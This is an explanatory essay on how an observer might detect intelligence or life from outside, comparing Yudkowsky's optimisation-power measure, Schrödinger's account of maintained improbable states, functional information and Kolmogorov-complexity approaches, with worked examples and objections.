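# Optimisation and the maintenance of improbable states as signs of intelligence

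## The detection problem and the two proposed signs

The detection problem is how to tell from the outside that a mind is or was present, without knowing what it is made of or what its aims are. It comes up in the search for extraterrestrial life, in biology, and in AI research, where people have to judge systems whose workings they may not understand.

Suppose an explorer on another planet finds a grey block on a plain, with meshing toothed wheels inside it. In a rock hollow nearby, she finds a patch of warm slurry that stays at the same temperature day and night and closes again after she pushes a rod through it. She has to decide whether a mind made the block, and whether the slurry contains anything alive, let alone anything with a mind. Her experience of Earth is of limited help, because she cannot count on finding DNA or writing and does not know how this planet's rocks and fluids behave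 when left to themselves. She needs a sign that would hold for minds very unlike her own.

One proposed sign of intelligence is optimisation, in which a mind ranks possible outcomes and pushes the world towards the ones it ranks high. If those outcomes are rare among all the possibilities, reaching one is unlikely to be luck. The main sources for this account are two 2008 essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI. *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a car, and someone had to find one of those arrangements to build it. *Measuring Optimization Power* develops a way to express this rarity as a number. An explorer using this account would ask how often metal would end up as a train of meshing wheels if nothing had steered it there.

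The other proposed sign is persistence. Most organised things run down. Hot bodies cool, mixtures spread out, and moving parts stop. On the maintenance account, a system shows that it is alive, or that it has a mind, by keeping itself in a state its surroundings would otherwise destroy. The reference point is *What is Life?* (1944), a short book for lay readers in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed that we call a piece of matter alive when it goes on moving and exchanging material with its environment for much longer than lifeless matter would in similar circumstances. He attributed this persistence to the order an organism draws from its food. An explorer who takes this view asks what the slurry takes in and what would happen to it if the supply stopped.

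The contrast between these two accounts comes from comparing work in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them), theoretical biology, astrobiology and the philosophy of mind, not from a named debate between two schools. Schrödinger wanted to know how physics could account for living cells, and he offered no test of intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted a notion of intelligence that would fit machines and natural selection as well as people, and used alien machinery only as an illustration. The fields do borrow from each other, though. For example, Yudkowsky describes his measure as a kind of "negentropy", short for Schrödinger's "negative entropy", but counts it relative to what a mind prefers. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidate definitions of intelligence. Two of them, optimising rewards and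 adapting to an environment, resemble the two accounts, but Chen prefers a third, built on prediction.

Astrobiology has given the question less attention than an outsider might expect. In *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, DeMarines (2026) reviewed the programme of the field's largest conference that year and found 23 sessions on biosignatures (observations best explained by life) and one on technosignatures (observations best explained by technology). No session and only one abstract treated intelligence as a subject in its own right.

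### Bits, baselines and entropy

Both accounts depend on improbability, which is convenient to measure in bits. An event with a probability of one in 2<sup>n</sup> carries n bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten heads in a row (one in 1,024) carry 10 bits, and an event with a probability of about one in a million carries 20 bits. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. Bits also keep the numbers readable, since odds of one in a trillion trillion come to about 80 bits. Any exact sequence of ten heads and tails is as improbable as ten heads, so bits alone do not show that an outcome is special. The optimisation account therefore also ranks outcomes and measures how improbable it was to do at least as well as the actual outcome.

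The number of bits also depends on the baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes if no optimiser or self-maintaining system were at work. Suppose the explorer finds ten flat stones in a row, each with its dark face up. If a falling stone is equally likely to land either way, the row's improbability is 10 bits. If she then learns that the pale face is heavier, so that nine stones in ten land dark face up, the probability of the same row rises to about 35 per cent and its improbability drops to 1.5 bits. A geologist on Earth can often estimate a baseline from long experience, but the explorer has to estimate hers on a planet where she has seen very little.

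Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its possible states. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, the entropy is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to find it. If the marble is certain to be in the first box, the entropy is zero. If it is in the first box half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the third and fourth an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Physicists apply the same idea to atoms. Schrödinger gives the formula as entropy = k log D, where D measures the atomic disorder of a body and k is a constant that sets the units. D rises when sugar spreads from one corner of a glass through all the water, or when heat melts a crystal.

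A system through which no energy or matter flows eventually settles into equilibrium, where nothing observable happens any more. This can take longer than a casual observer would wait. Schrödinger describes a glass of pure water and a glass of sugared water in a sealed case at constant temperature. At first nothing seems to happen. After a day or so, it becomes clear that the pure water is slowly evaporating and condensing on the sugar solution, which overflows. The system reaches equilibrium only when the glass of pure water is empty.

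A steady state can look as quiet as equilibrium, but it depends on a continuing flow. When the tap of a bath runs as fast as the drain empties it, the water level stays constant and would look the same in a photograph as that of a still pond. If the tap is turned off, the bath empties, while the pond stays as it was. Living bodies resemble the bath, since an adult organism keeps roughly the same content of matter and energy while both pass through it. The explorer therefore cannot learn much about the slurry from its constancy alone. She needs to find out whether something feeds it. Even if something does, the slurry may not be alive, because a flow of energy can sustain a steady state in lifeless things too.

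A test for life or mind can give a false positive, reporting life or mind where there is none, or a false negative, missing it where it exists. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of metabolism, and some of the results looked positive. Many researchers still ruled out biology because the landers had found no organic molecules. According to Universe Today's *Defining Life II*, scientists have since learned that the soil does contain organic molecules, which perchlorate salts may have destroyed during Viking's analysis. Researchers disagree about whether ruling out biology avoided a false positive or was a false negative.

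A positive result is less reliable when the thing being tested for is rare. Suppose that one planet in a hundred has life, and that a test gives a positive result for nine in ten living planets and one in twenty dead ones. Among 1,000 planets, nine of the ten living ones would test positive, and so would about 50 of the 990 dead ones. Fewer than one in six positive results would then come from a living planet.

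The two errors also lead to different harms. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) write in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that wrongly crediting a machine with experience may divert resources and rights away from humans and animals, while wrongly denying that it has experience may leave suffering on a vast scale without legal protection. They add that evolution may have favoured seeing minds too readily, because overlooking a real agent was potentially more dangerous than imagining one. If they are right, the explorer has a reason to distrust her first impression of the block.

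### Life, agency, intelligence and consciousness

Talk of "detecting a mind" can run together four things that need separate evidence.

Life has no settled formal definition, but the working definition in most of the search for it is a system that sustains itself through metabolism and reproduces with inherited variation. A self-renewing film of cells in the slurry would count as life even if nothing in it could solve a problem.

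Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) collect the features that different writers have required of agents, including goal-directedness, a sense of owning one's decisions, independence, and the ability to model oneself or one's surroundings, but they choose none of these as the definition. They worry about inferring agency from outward behaviour alone, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and circumstances can hide a real capacity, as when the best poker player at the table loses on bad cards. They propose examining the internal mechanism instead, and argue that an agent must at least be able to change how it processes information as a result of its own past activity. They present this only as a necessary condition. The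 explorer would find it hard to apply, since it requires access to the mechanism.

Intelligence is roughly the ability to find ways to reach goals across a range of situations. Chen finds no widely agreed definition, and follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking whether a definition serves its purpose well rather than whether it is true. In 2018 a committee on terms for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, defined intelligence as the capacity to build technology that astronomers could detect. This definition suits the search, but DeMarines objects that it leaves out everything intelligence does before a civilisation reaches that point. Strong radio signals have been leaving Earth for only about a century, so a radio test would have missed all earlier human intelligence.

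Consciousness is experience as felt from within, which makes it the hardest of the four to observe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, points out that abilities such as spatial orientation, or keeping track of one's own thinking, can in principle exist without it. One can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it turns on the heating when it finds the room too cold, without any evidence that it has an inner life. Kagan and colleagues describe people with a form of blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, who respond to things in front of them without being conscious of seeing them. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) allows for the reverse, a system that has experiences but does not act.

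Evidence for one of the four is therefore not by itself evidence for another. Living cells need not be intelligent, and a machine might be intelligent without being alive. Some theories connect them more closely, however. Chandaria and colleagues treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, yet find that the indicators of consciousness overlap heavily with the features that general intelligence requires. When they applied their method to current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter. The optimisation account concerns intelligence, the maintenance account primarily concerns life, and neither contains a test for consciousness.

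### The test cases

Seven familiar things are useful for trying out the two accounts, because we already know a good deal about how each of them works.

- A star holds a nearly constant size and brightness for millions or billions of years while it burns its nuclear fuel.
- A hurricane keeps its shape for days or weeks on heat drawn from warm seawater.
- A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push.
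- A thermostat turns the heating on and off to keep a room near a set temperature, and Kagan and colleagues call it a classic example in discussions of agency.
- A bacterium feeds, repairs itself, divides, and in many species swims towards food.
- A chess program such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, reaches winning positions by moves that its opponents cannot foresee.
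- An abandoned machine, like the explorer's grey block, no longer does anything, and its makers are gone; its nearest relative on Earth is the worked flint, which, as DeMarines notes, archaeologists can still identify long after every account of who made it, or why, has disappeared.

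## Measuring how improbable an achieved outcome is

To put a number on the grey block, the explorer would need to know what its makers wanted. Working out unknown goals is a separate problem, so suppose for now that she knows the goal. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power then takes three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Add up the baseline probabilities of the outcome that happened and of all the others that are at least as good.
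3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total.

In symbols, OP(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(an outcome at least as good as x), where x is the outcome achieved and P is the baseline probability.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the AI safety researchers MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. The baseline probability of an outcome at least that good is two in eight, or one in four, which comes to 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score zero, because all eight outcomes are at least as good as the worst. If the top two outcomes each had a baseline probability of one in 32, second place would score 4 bits.

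Drawing one of the eight outcomes at random also gives about 1.1 bits on average. But luck rarely produces a high score, since the baseline probability of n bits or more is at most one in 2<sup>n</sup>. Yudkowsky therefore treats a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence of an optimiser. One reader of his essay pointed out that the strength of this evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have done. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though luck produces such an outcome only about once in a thousand times.

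Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as optimisation power alone, partly because a very narrow ability can produce many bits of optimisation in one domain. Deep Blue's wins over Kasparov represented many bits, since randomly chosen legal moves would almost never beat a world champion, but the program could only play chess. Someone who can plan a journey, mend a pump and learn a new game can steer many more kinds of outcome, even if she loses to Deep Blue every time. "Efficient" takes into account the resources used, so a process that tries everything ranks below one that succeeds in a few attempts.

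The raw bit count also increases with repetition. A robot that solves a puzzle with eight positions scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the robot solves it again, it scores another 3 bits without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the program had to find good moves in every game.

### The same formula in biology

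Five years before Yudkowsky's essay, the biologist Jack Szostak proposed nearly the same quantity for molecules, which he called "functional information". Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) explains that the usual measures of complexity depend on how concisely an exact sequence can be specified, but in biology many different sequences may do the same job. Szostak's measure allows for this. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) gives it as I = −log<sub>2</sub> F, where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a chosen function at least as well as the given one. Configurations are ranked by how well they perform the function, instead of by preference as in Yudkowsky's measure, and the simplest version treats them all as equally likely.

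The paper's first example is a ten-letter message reporting a house fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. The paper's guess is that about 1,000 ten-letter strings, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring the fire brigade quickly to roughly the right place. There are about 141 trillion possible strings, so a message that works carries about 37 bits (the published figure is 36).

An exact calculation requires a list of all the configurations and a measurement of how well each one works. RNA comes closer to allowing this than most things in biology. Some short strands of RNA, called aptamers, fold into shapes that bind a particular molecule, and chemists can make vast numbers of random strands and select the ones that bind. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven aptamers that bind GTP, a small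 molecule found in living cells. They measured how much information it takes to specify each binding structure. A position that must hold a particular one of RNA's four building blocks adds 2 bits, and a position that can hold any of them adds none. A structure that bound GTP ten times more tightly needed about 10 more bits, which is equivalent to fixing five more positions and makes the structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences.

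The eleven aptamers covered a nearly 900-fold range in binding strength, or, at this rate, almost 30 bits between the weakest and the strongest. In *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, Carothers, Davis and colleagues later worked out the shape of one of the tighter binders. It has 41 building blocks, so specifying its exact sequence would take 82 bits, but its binding structure requires only about 45. Much of that information is needed to hold the strand in shape, and comparatively little for direct contacts with the GTP.

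Hazen and colleagues also ran the calculation on Avida, a virtual world of small computer programs. About one in a thousand random programs of around a hundred instructions could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so the ability to perform any operation at all scores about 10 bits. Their plot of functional information against performance had gaps. They suggest that the programs fall into separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum performance. An explorer who estimates bits from a single example of a gear train, unaware that there are several unrelated ways to build one, will therefore underestimate F and overestimate the score.

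Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, went further and proposed a law of nature under which a system's functional information increases whenever many of its possible configurations undergo selection for some function. They intend the law to cover stars that forge heavier elements and planets whose minerals diversify, as well as living things. A mineral's function may simply be to persist. The first minerals in the cosmos were of about 20 kinds, and Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds.

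The proposal has met considerable resistance. Sara Walker, co-author of a rival theory of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she could not see how an experiment would show it to be right or wrong. Robert Hazen, one of its proposers, concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for most physical objects, even in principle. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose motions nobody can calculate exactly but which can be approximated well enough to steer spacecraft through it. Wong and colleagues offer one test. If the law holds on Saturn's moon Titan, the chemistry there may have favoured graphene, a form of carbon that can store hydrogen and so help to replenish the methane in the moon's atmosphere. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for graphene there.

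Biologists have objected to the language of selection. Root-Bernstein argued in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (2024) that the phrase "selection for" does not fit the way evolutionary biologists understand selection. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues called this a matter of semantics in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) and denied that their law needs any agent driving nature towards a goal. Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist quoted in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), writes somewhat sarcastically of physicists, chemists and geologists setting out to rescue evolutionary science. Hazen and Wong restated the law in a 2026 book, *Time's Second Arrow*, and a reviewer at Integral World found the idea exciting but in need of much more scrutiny.

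Part of the law follows from the definition of functional information. Selection for a function favours configurations that perform it better. Among a fixed set of configurations, better performers are never more common than worse ones, so functional information can only rise. The open question is how widely such selection operates outside life. But even in biology, selection produces very high scores without any mind, so the explorer cannot tell from a high score alone whether a mind was involved. This would not trouble Yudkowsky, who counts natural selection as an optimiser.

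### Objections to the measure

Suppose someone tells a fool the password to a huge, abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but few people would call him more intelligent. His advantage comes from knowing of an action that would not occur to Einstein, not from strength or status. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence does not easily settle the case, because money is useful in almost every domain. Changing the baseline works better. If we compare the fool with other people who have the same password, his score drops to almost nothing, because most of them would log in too.

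A brilliant machine with no arms, no network connection and nobody to talk to changes no outcomes, so its optimisation power is zero. Optimisation power measures the influence a mind has exerted on the world, and an observer who relies on it will miss any mind that has exerted none.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million bits. The first requires all the bits to be the same, and the second requires them to form a music file that plays a good song. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings pass the first task, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings play good songs, so the song scores lower, although writing it seems to take far more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we see at once that a very short program solves it. Someone who could only submit random strings and find out whether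 each one passed would have more trouble with the first task than the second. He thinks our sense of what is impressive depends on many facts about human minds, and that one could build up that sense from optimisation power, which is a simpler quantity.

That argument justifies the arithmetic, but it does not help an observer who finds 10 million zeros on an alien disk, since a stuck switch could have written them. She could instead use a Solomonoff prior, a baseline that generates strings by running random programs rather than flipping coins. Strings that short programs can produce are likely under this baseline, so a row of identical bits scores very low, while a song that takes a much longer program to produce remains improbable.

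A highly capable machine can score low if its goal was likely to be met anyway. Suppose a machine's only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then encloses a star in solar collectors to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. The coin already had roughly an even chance of not landing heads, so the machine scores at most about 1 bit. This is a fair measure of how much the machine changed the outcome, but a poor guide to its abilities. A harder goal would be a better test, since keeping 100 coins from landing heads would score about 100 bits. An observer who found the solar collectors would have no reason to score the coin, and would instead ask how often matter forms solar collectors around a star.

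A more practical complaint is that the formula has no term for time, energy or the number of attempts. Picking the best of a thousand random designs gives about 10 bits, and picking the best of a million gives about 20, with no skill beyond telling better from worse. Chemists use large numbers of attempts in this way to find ribozymes, which are RNA strands that speed up chemical reactions. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* puts the frequency of some working ribozymes at about one in 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>13</sup> random sequences, which is 40 to 43 bits. A typical experiment starts with about 10<sup>15</sup> sequences, so 100 to 1,000 of them already work before any selection begins.

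The usual reply distinguishes power from effort. Power is how far the outcome departs from the baseline, and an outsider can observe it without knowing how the optimiser works. Effort depends on the search method and the problem. A climber who always steps uphill will reach the top of a single hill, but in a mountain range he may get stuck on a foothill. Yudkowsky accounts for effort in his definition of intelligence but not in optimisation power. The explorer will rarely know how much effort went into what she finds, but she can compare the bits with the number of chances the planet has had to produce it. Forty bits would be astonishing from a single throw of pebbles but ordinary in an ocean that has been mixing chemicals for a billion years.

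The baseline for measuring improbability should describe what happens without an optimiser. For any path that a thrown stone might take, physicists can calculate a number called the action from the stone's kinetic and potential energy along the way. In ordinary cases the stone follows the path with the least action. If we rank all conceivable paths by their action and treat them as equally likely, every stone achieves the best possible result, and its score is infinite. But stones obey the laws of motion with or without an optimiser, so under a baseline that includes those laws, the path is almost certain and scores close to zero. Yudkowsky adds that talk of goals has to improve our predictions. If we already know that a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't improve them.

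### The choice of baseline

Several of these replies depend on changing the baseline, which can alter the score far more than it did for the explorer's row of stones. A grain of table salt contains roughly 10<sup>18</sup> sodium and chloride ions in strict alternation. If the baseline is a random placement of the two kinds on the crystal's sites, the alternation scores about 10<sup>18</sup> bits. Counting arrangements in this way is easy but gives absurd results. If the baseline includes the chemistry of drying brine, alternation nearly always occurs, so the score is close to zero.

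The choice of baseline matters even in the laboratory. The GTP aptamers came from a pool in which half the strands contained a stem and loop designed by chemists, and seven of the eleven aptamers came from that half. Each of those seven was more likely to occur in this pool than in one made up of completely random strands.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the baseline as the outcome expected if nobody acted, or if the agent took some default action. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 critique, suggests comparing the agent with a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing. Both approaches work when the observer already knows where the agent is and can imagine it doing nothing.

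Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, has argued that this makes the method circular. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a strange city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. To score the friend, we compare the trip with one that turns at random at every junction. But nobody who knew about the friend would expect a random trip. To construct the baseline, an observer has to ignore the fact that the friend is steering while keeping everything else she knows about the city, which she can do only if she has already identified the friend as an agent. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking on agents we have already located than for finding them.

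This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the measure as a detector. It is less severe when the observer can study something that no agent could have affected. A geologist can learn how flint breaks from rocks older than any toolmaker. The explorer might study parts of the planet that seem untouched, but she would still have to judge whether they were.

Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to the use of probabilities. They argued that probabilities describe what an observer knows, so a measure built on them describes the observer's ignorance and not the optimiser. If I write a program and know exactly what it will do, its output does not surprise me, so such a measure would not count my program as an optimiser. If I knew everything, it would not count anything as one.

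One reply is that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimiser, so knowing that there is one does not change it. Another reply uses the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Suppose its owner thinks a room would have only a one in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. The robot then scores 11 bits for tidying it. If the owner learns more about the room and becomes even surer that it would have stayed untidy, the robot's score goes up. We could also run an experiment instead of imagining the alternative, recording what happens to the same messy room with the robot and without it.

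The experiment shows that the robot makes a difference, but the score still depends on the observer. If the room never tidies itself in any trial, the observed frequency is zero and the score is infinite. To get a finite score, the owner has to choose some small probability. One in 2,048 gives 11 bits and one in a million gives 20, and a few dozen trials would not be enough to distinguish between them. The explorer cannot rerun the planet's history even once. Wong and colleagues say that functional information depends on context but is not subjective, because the function and the environment can be specified objectively. That is reasonable for an aptamer in a test tube, where chemists control both, but much harder to apply to an object whose history nobody knows.

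### The impossibility result

Yudkowsky's formula uses the order of the outcomes but ignores how much better one is than another. If someone achieves the second best of three equally likely outcomes, the score is about 0.6 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* also notes that a ranking alone gives no way to compare gambles. Alex Altair, who has studied how to define optimisation, does not see this as a defect. He thinks of optimisation as movement up an order. In his view, only agents that must choose between uncertain results need to know how much better one state is than another.

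MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would use this extra information. They started from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The unit and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a good measure should give the same answer if all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. John Wentworth's method of translating utilities into probabilities does not, since doubling the utilities also doubles the differences in bits. Their own first attempt measured every outcome against the worst one, but they abandoned it because a catastrophe with no chance of happening could change the scores.

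A follow-up in August 2023 listed the desired properties of a measure that would compare the baseline distribution with the distribution of outcomes an action produces. In the table, "expected utility" means average utility weighted by probability.

| Requirement | What it means | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A small change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump | No | Yes |
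| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for no change | An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero | No | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | An action with higher expected utility always scores higher | No | Yes |
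| Convex-linearity | Choosing between two actions by lottery scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes | No |

They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", by which they mainly meant that it should offer some insight that expected utility does not.

One of their examples shows that Yudkowsky's measure fails strict monotonicity. In it, three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, so its expected utility is only 2, but its average score is higher, at 0.79 bits. The measure also fails the zero requirement, because an action that leaves the probabilities unchanged still scores above zero on average through luck.

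The first six requirements can all hold together, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that they leave very little freedom in how to score an action. Convex-linearity requires an action's score to be an average of scores for single outcomes. Strict monotonicity requires these outcome scores to rank every possible gamble in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so the outcome scores are the utilities on another scale. The zero requirement fixes the zero point at the baseline's expected utility, and the remaining requirements restrict the choice of unit.

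The remaining candidate is the gain in expected utility, measured in some unit. Suppose that doing nothing yields an average utility of 50, an action yields an average of 80, and the unit is the distance between two reference outcomes worth 0 and 100. The action then scores 0.3. This measure satisfies the first six requirements but fails the seventh, that it be interesting, because it adds nothing to the utilities themselves. "Interesting" has no formal definition, so this last step is a judgement rather than a proof. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that a subtler choice of unit might be worthwhile, but they regard the result as moderately strong evidence that one of the six requirements must be dropped.

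Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's, so disturbance beyond that minimum does not count. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p log<sub>2</sub>(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is the baseline distribution and q the new one. The measure subtracts a matching term for actions that make things worse.

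Suppose someone wants a fair coin to land tails. Under this measure, an action that leaves the chance of tails at 50 per cent scores zero, and one that raises it to 99 per cent scores about 2.3 bits. The score grows without limit as the chance approaches certainty, so the machine that vaporised its coin would no longer be capped at 1 bit. If someone picks between the two actions by tossing another coin, the overall chance of tails is 74.5 per cent, which scores about 0.2 bits, although the two separate scores average nearly 1.2.

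The drawback is that an action's score is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to defining entropy without defining how much information each event carries. This is a problem for the explorer because the block is a single outcome. To use Garrabrant's measure as intended, she would have to estimate the range of things the block's makers might have produced and the range the planet might have produced without them.

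## Recognising a product of intelligence without knowing its purpose

To calculate optimisation power, an observer needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, and the explorer does not know how the makers of the grey block ranked theirs. She could invent a ranking, but she could then give any outcome the highest score. Suppose a heap of gravel could have settled in any of 2<sup>1,000</sup> equally likely ways. A ranking that puts its actual arrangement first and every other arrangement below it gives the heap 1,000 bits, the highest possible score. If any ranking may count as a goal, every outcome is perfectly optimised for some goal, and the explorer cannot use the measure to distinguish a set of gears from a heap of gravel.

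In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), an unfinished essay, Alex Altair argues that probability theory already resolves this paradox. Every sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, about one in a million. Yet 20 heads in a row would make most people suspect the coin, and a jumble of heads and tails would not. Altair attributes the difference to the other hypotheses people have in mind. Before the tosses, he gives a fair coin a probability of 0.999 and a coin that always lands heads a probability of 0.0001. Applying Bayes' theorem means multiplying each prior by the probability of 20 heads under that hypothesis. This gives 0.999/1,048,576, or about 0.00000095, for the fair coin and 0.0001 for the trick coin, so the trick coin is now about 105 times as likely.

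Altair leaves the remaining probability of 0.0009 for other possibilities, such as a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. That coin has a 12 per cent chance of producing 20 heads. If it were assigned the whole 0.0009, it would be slightly more probable after the tosses than the coin that always lands heads. The tosses nearly rule out a fair coin, but they don't establish how the coin is biased.

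If the tosses give a jumble, we can imagine a coin fixed to produce exactly that jumble, which would explain the tosses perfectly. But there are more than a million such coins, one for each possible sequence, and before the tosses we had no reason to favour this one. If these coins share a prior of 0.0001 equally, the fair coin remains about 10,000 times as likely as the coin that fits. Likewise, a ranking made up to put this heap of gravel first is one of 2<sup>1,000</sup> similar rankings, so its prior is small enough to cancel the 1,000 bits.

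### Outcomes with short descriptions

This answer requires a rule for deciding which hypotheses should have larger priors. Altair proposes one based on Kolmogorov complexity, an idea that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. To apply it to a physical object, one first describes the object as a string.

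A string of 10,000 zeros has a very short program. The shortest program for a typical jumble is little more than "print" followed by the jumble itself. Short programs are scarce, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Some of these strings look random. The binary digits of pi, for example, show no obvious pattern, but a short program can compute them. Altair points out that anyone who noticed that a series of coin tosses matched these digits would stop believing the coin was fair.

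Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi (1997), in *The Miraculous Universal Distribution*, turn this into a comparison between chance and a cause. Fair coin tosses produce a given string of n bits with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. A cause that takes m bits to describe gets a prior of at least 2<sup>−m</sup>, so it is about 2<sup>n−m</sup> times as likely as chance. An observer can treat goals the same way. If an outcome scores n bits by a ranking that takes m bits to state, about n − m bits of evidence remain. To state the ranking that puts the gravel first, she has to describe the whole heap, which takes about 1,000 bits and leaves no evidence. If gears scored 1,000 bits by a ranking she could state in 200, she would still have 800 bits of evidence.

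Kirchherr and colleagues quote the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827), who imagined finding letters on a table in the order "Constantinople". He wrote that we would conclude someone had arranged them, but would suspect nothing if the word belonged to no language. Specifying fourteen random letters takes about 66 bits, while picking one word from a dictionary of 100,000 takes about 17. Someone who reads the language therefore has about 49 bits of evidence against chance, while someone who doesn't has almost none. The choice of programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a very long string but can account for all the evidence when the string is short, or when the find is a small object on a strange planet.

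Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be calculated by any general method. Compression software can show that a string has a short description, but not that it has none. It would miss the short program that generates the digits of pi, for example. In *draft inferring minimizers*, an unfinished follow-up, Altair concedes that the step from coin tosses to physical systems was an argument by analogy and asks exactly how the argument carries over.

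### Why a short description need not point to a mind

Altair expects optimised states to be compressible, whatever the goal. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, show when this is true. Their proof describes an outcome by a recipe: list every possible outcome, sort the list by how well each one meets the goal, and read off the entry at a given rank. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity and taking the size of the problem as given, they obtain

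K(outcome) ≤ K(set of possible outcomes) + K(goal) + K(rank) + a constant.

The set of all strings of a certain length is easy to describe, even though most of its members are not. If the goal is also simple, the best outcome has a short description, as the string in that set that ranks first by that goal. If the goal is to have as many ones as possible, for instance, the best string is all ones. But the worst string, all zeros, can be described just as briefly, as the one that ranks last. An outcome with a short description may therefore be a complete failure rather than a success.

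The proof gives no such guarantee for complicated goals. If the goal is to match a particular random string, the best outcome is that string, which no shorter program can produce. Altair's partial reply is that an optimiser carrying its goal inside itself is only a small part of the world, so its goal must have a much shorter description than the state of the whole world. This limit is weak when the evidence is one small object. The shape of the explorer's block might take a few thousand bits to describe, and a mind could hold a goal far longer than that.

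*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that strings that are hard to compress need not be noise. They may belong to a large class of strings that all meet some requirement, such as programs that work. One can describe such a string by specifying the class and the string's position in it, but if the class is large, the position alone takes many bits. A test for compressibility will therefore miss much of what minds produce, including any file that someone has already compressed well.

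False positives are at least as common. Minerals, bubbles and planets have simple shapes that no mind chose. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, explains many such shapes by the same argument about goals. Physical systems often settle into the state with the least energy, and the laws that determine energy are short, so the resulting states tend to be simple and symmetric. Many natural processes also show simplicity bias, meaning that random inputs produce simple outputs far more often than one would expect from the number of possible outputs. Random RNA strands, for example, most often take the simplest possible shape, in which the strand forms no internal bonds. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates simplicity bias to the mathematics of random programs.

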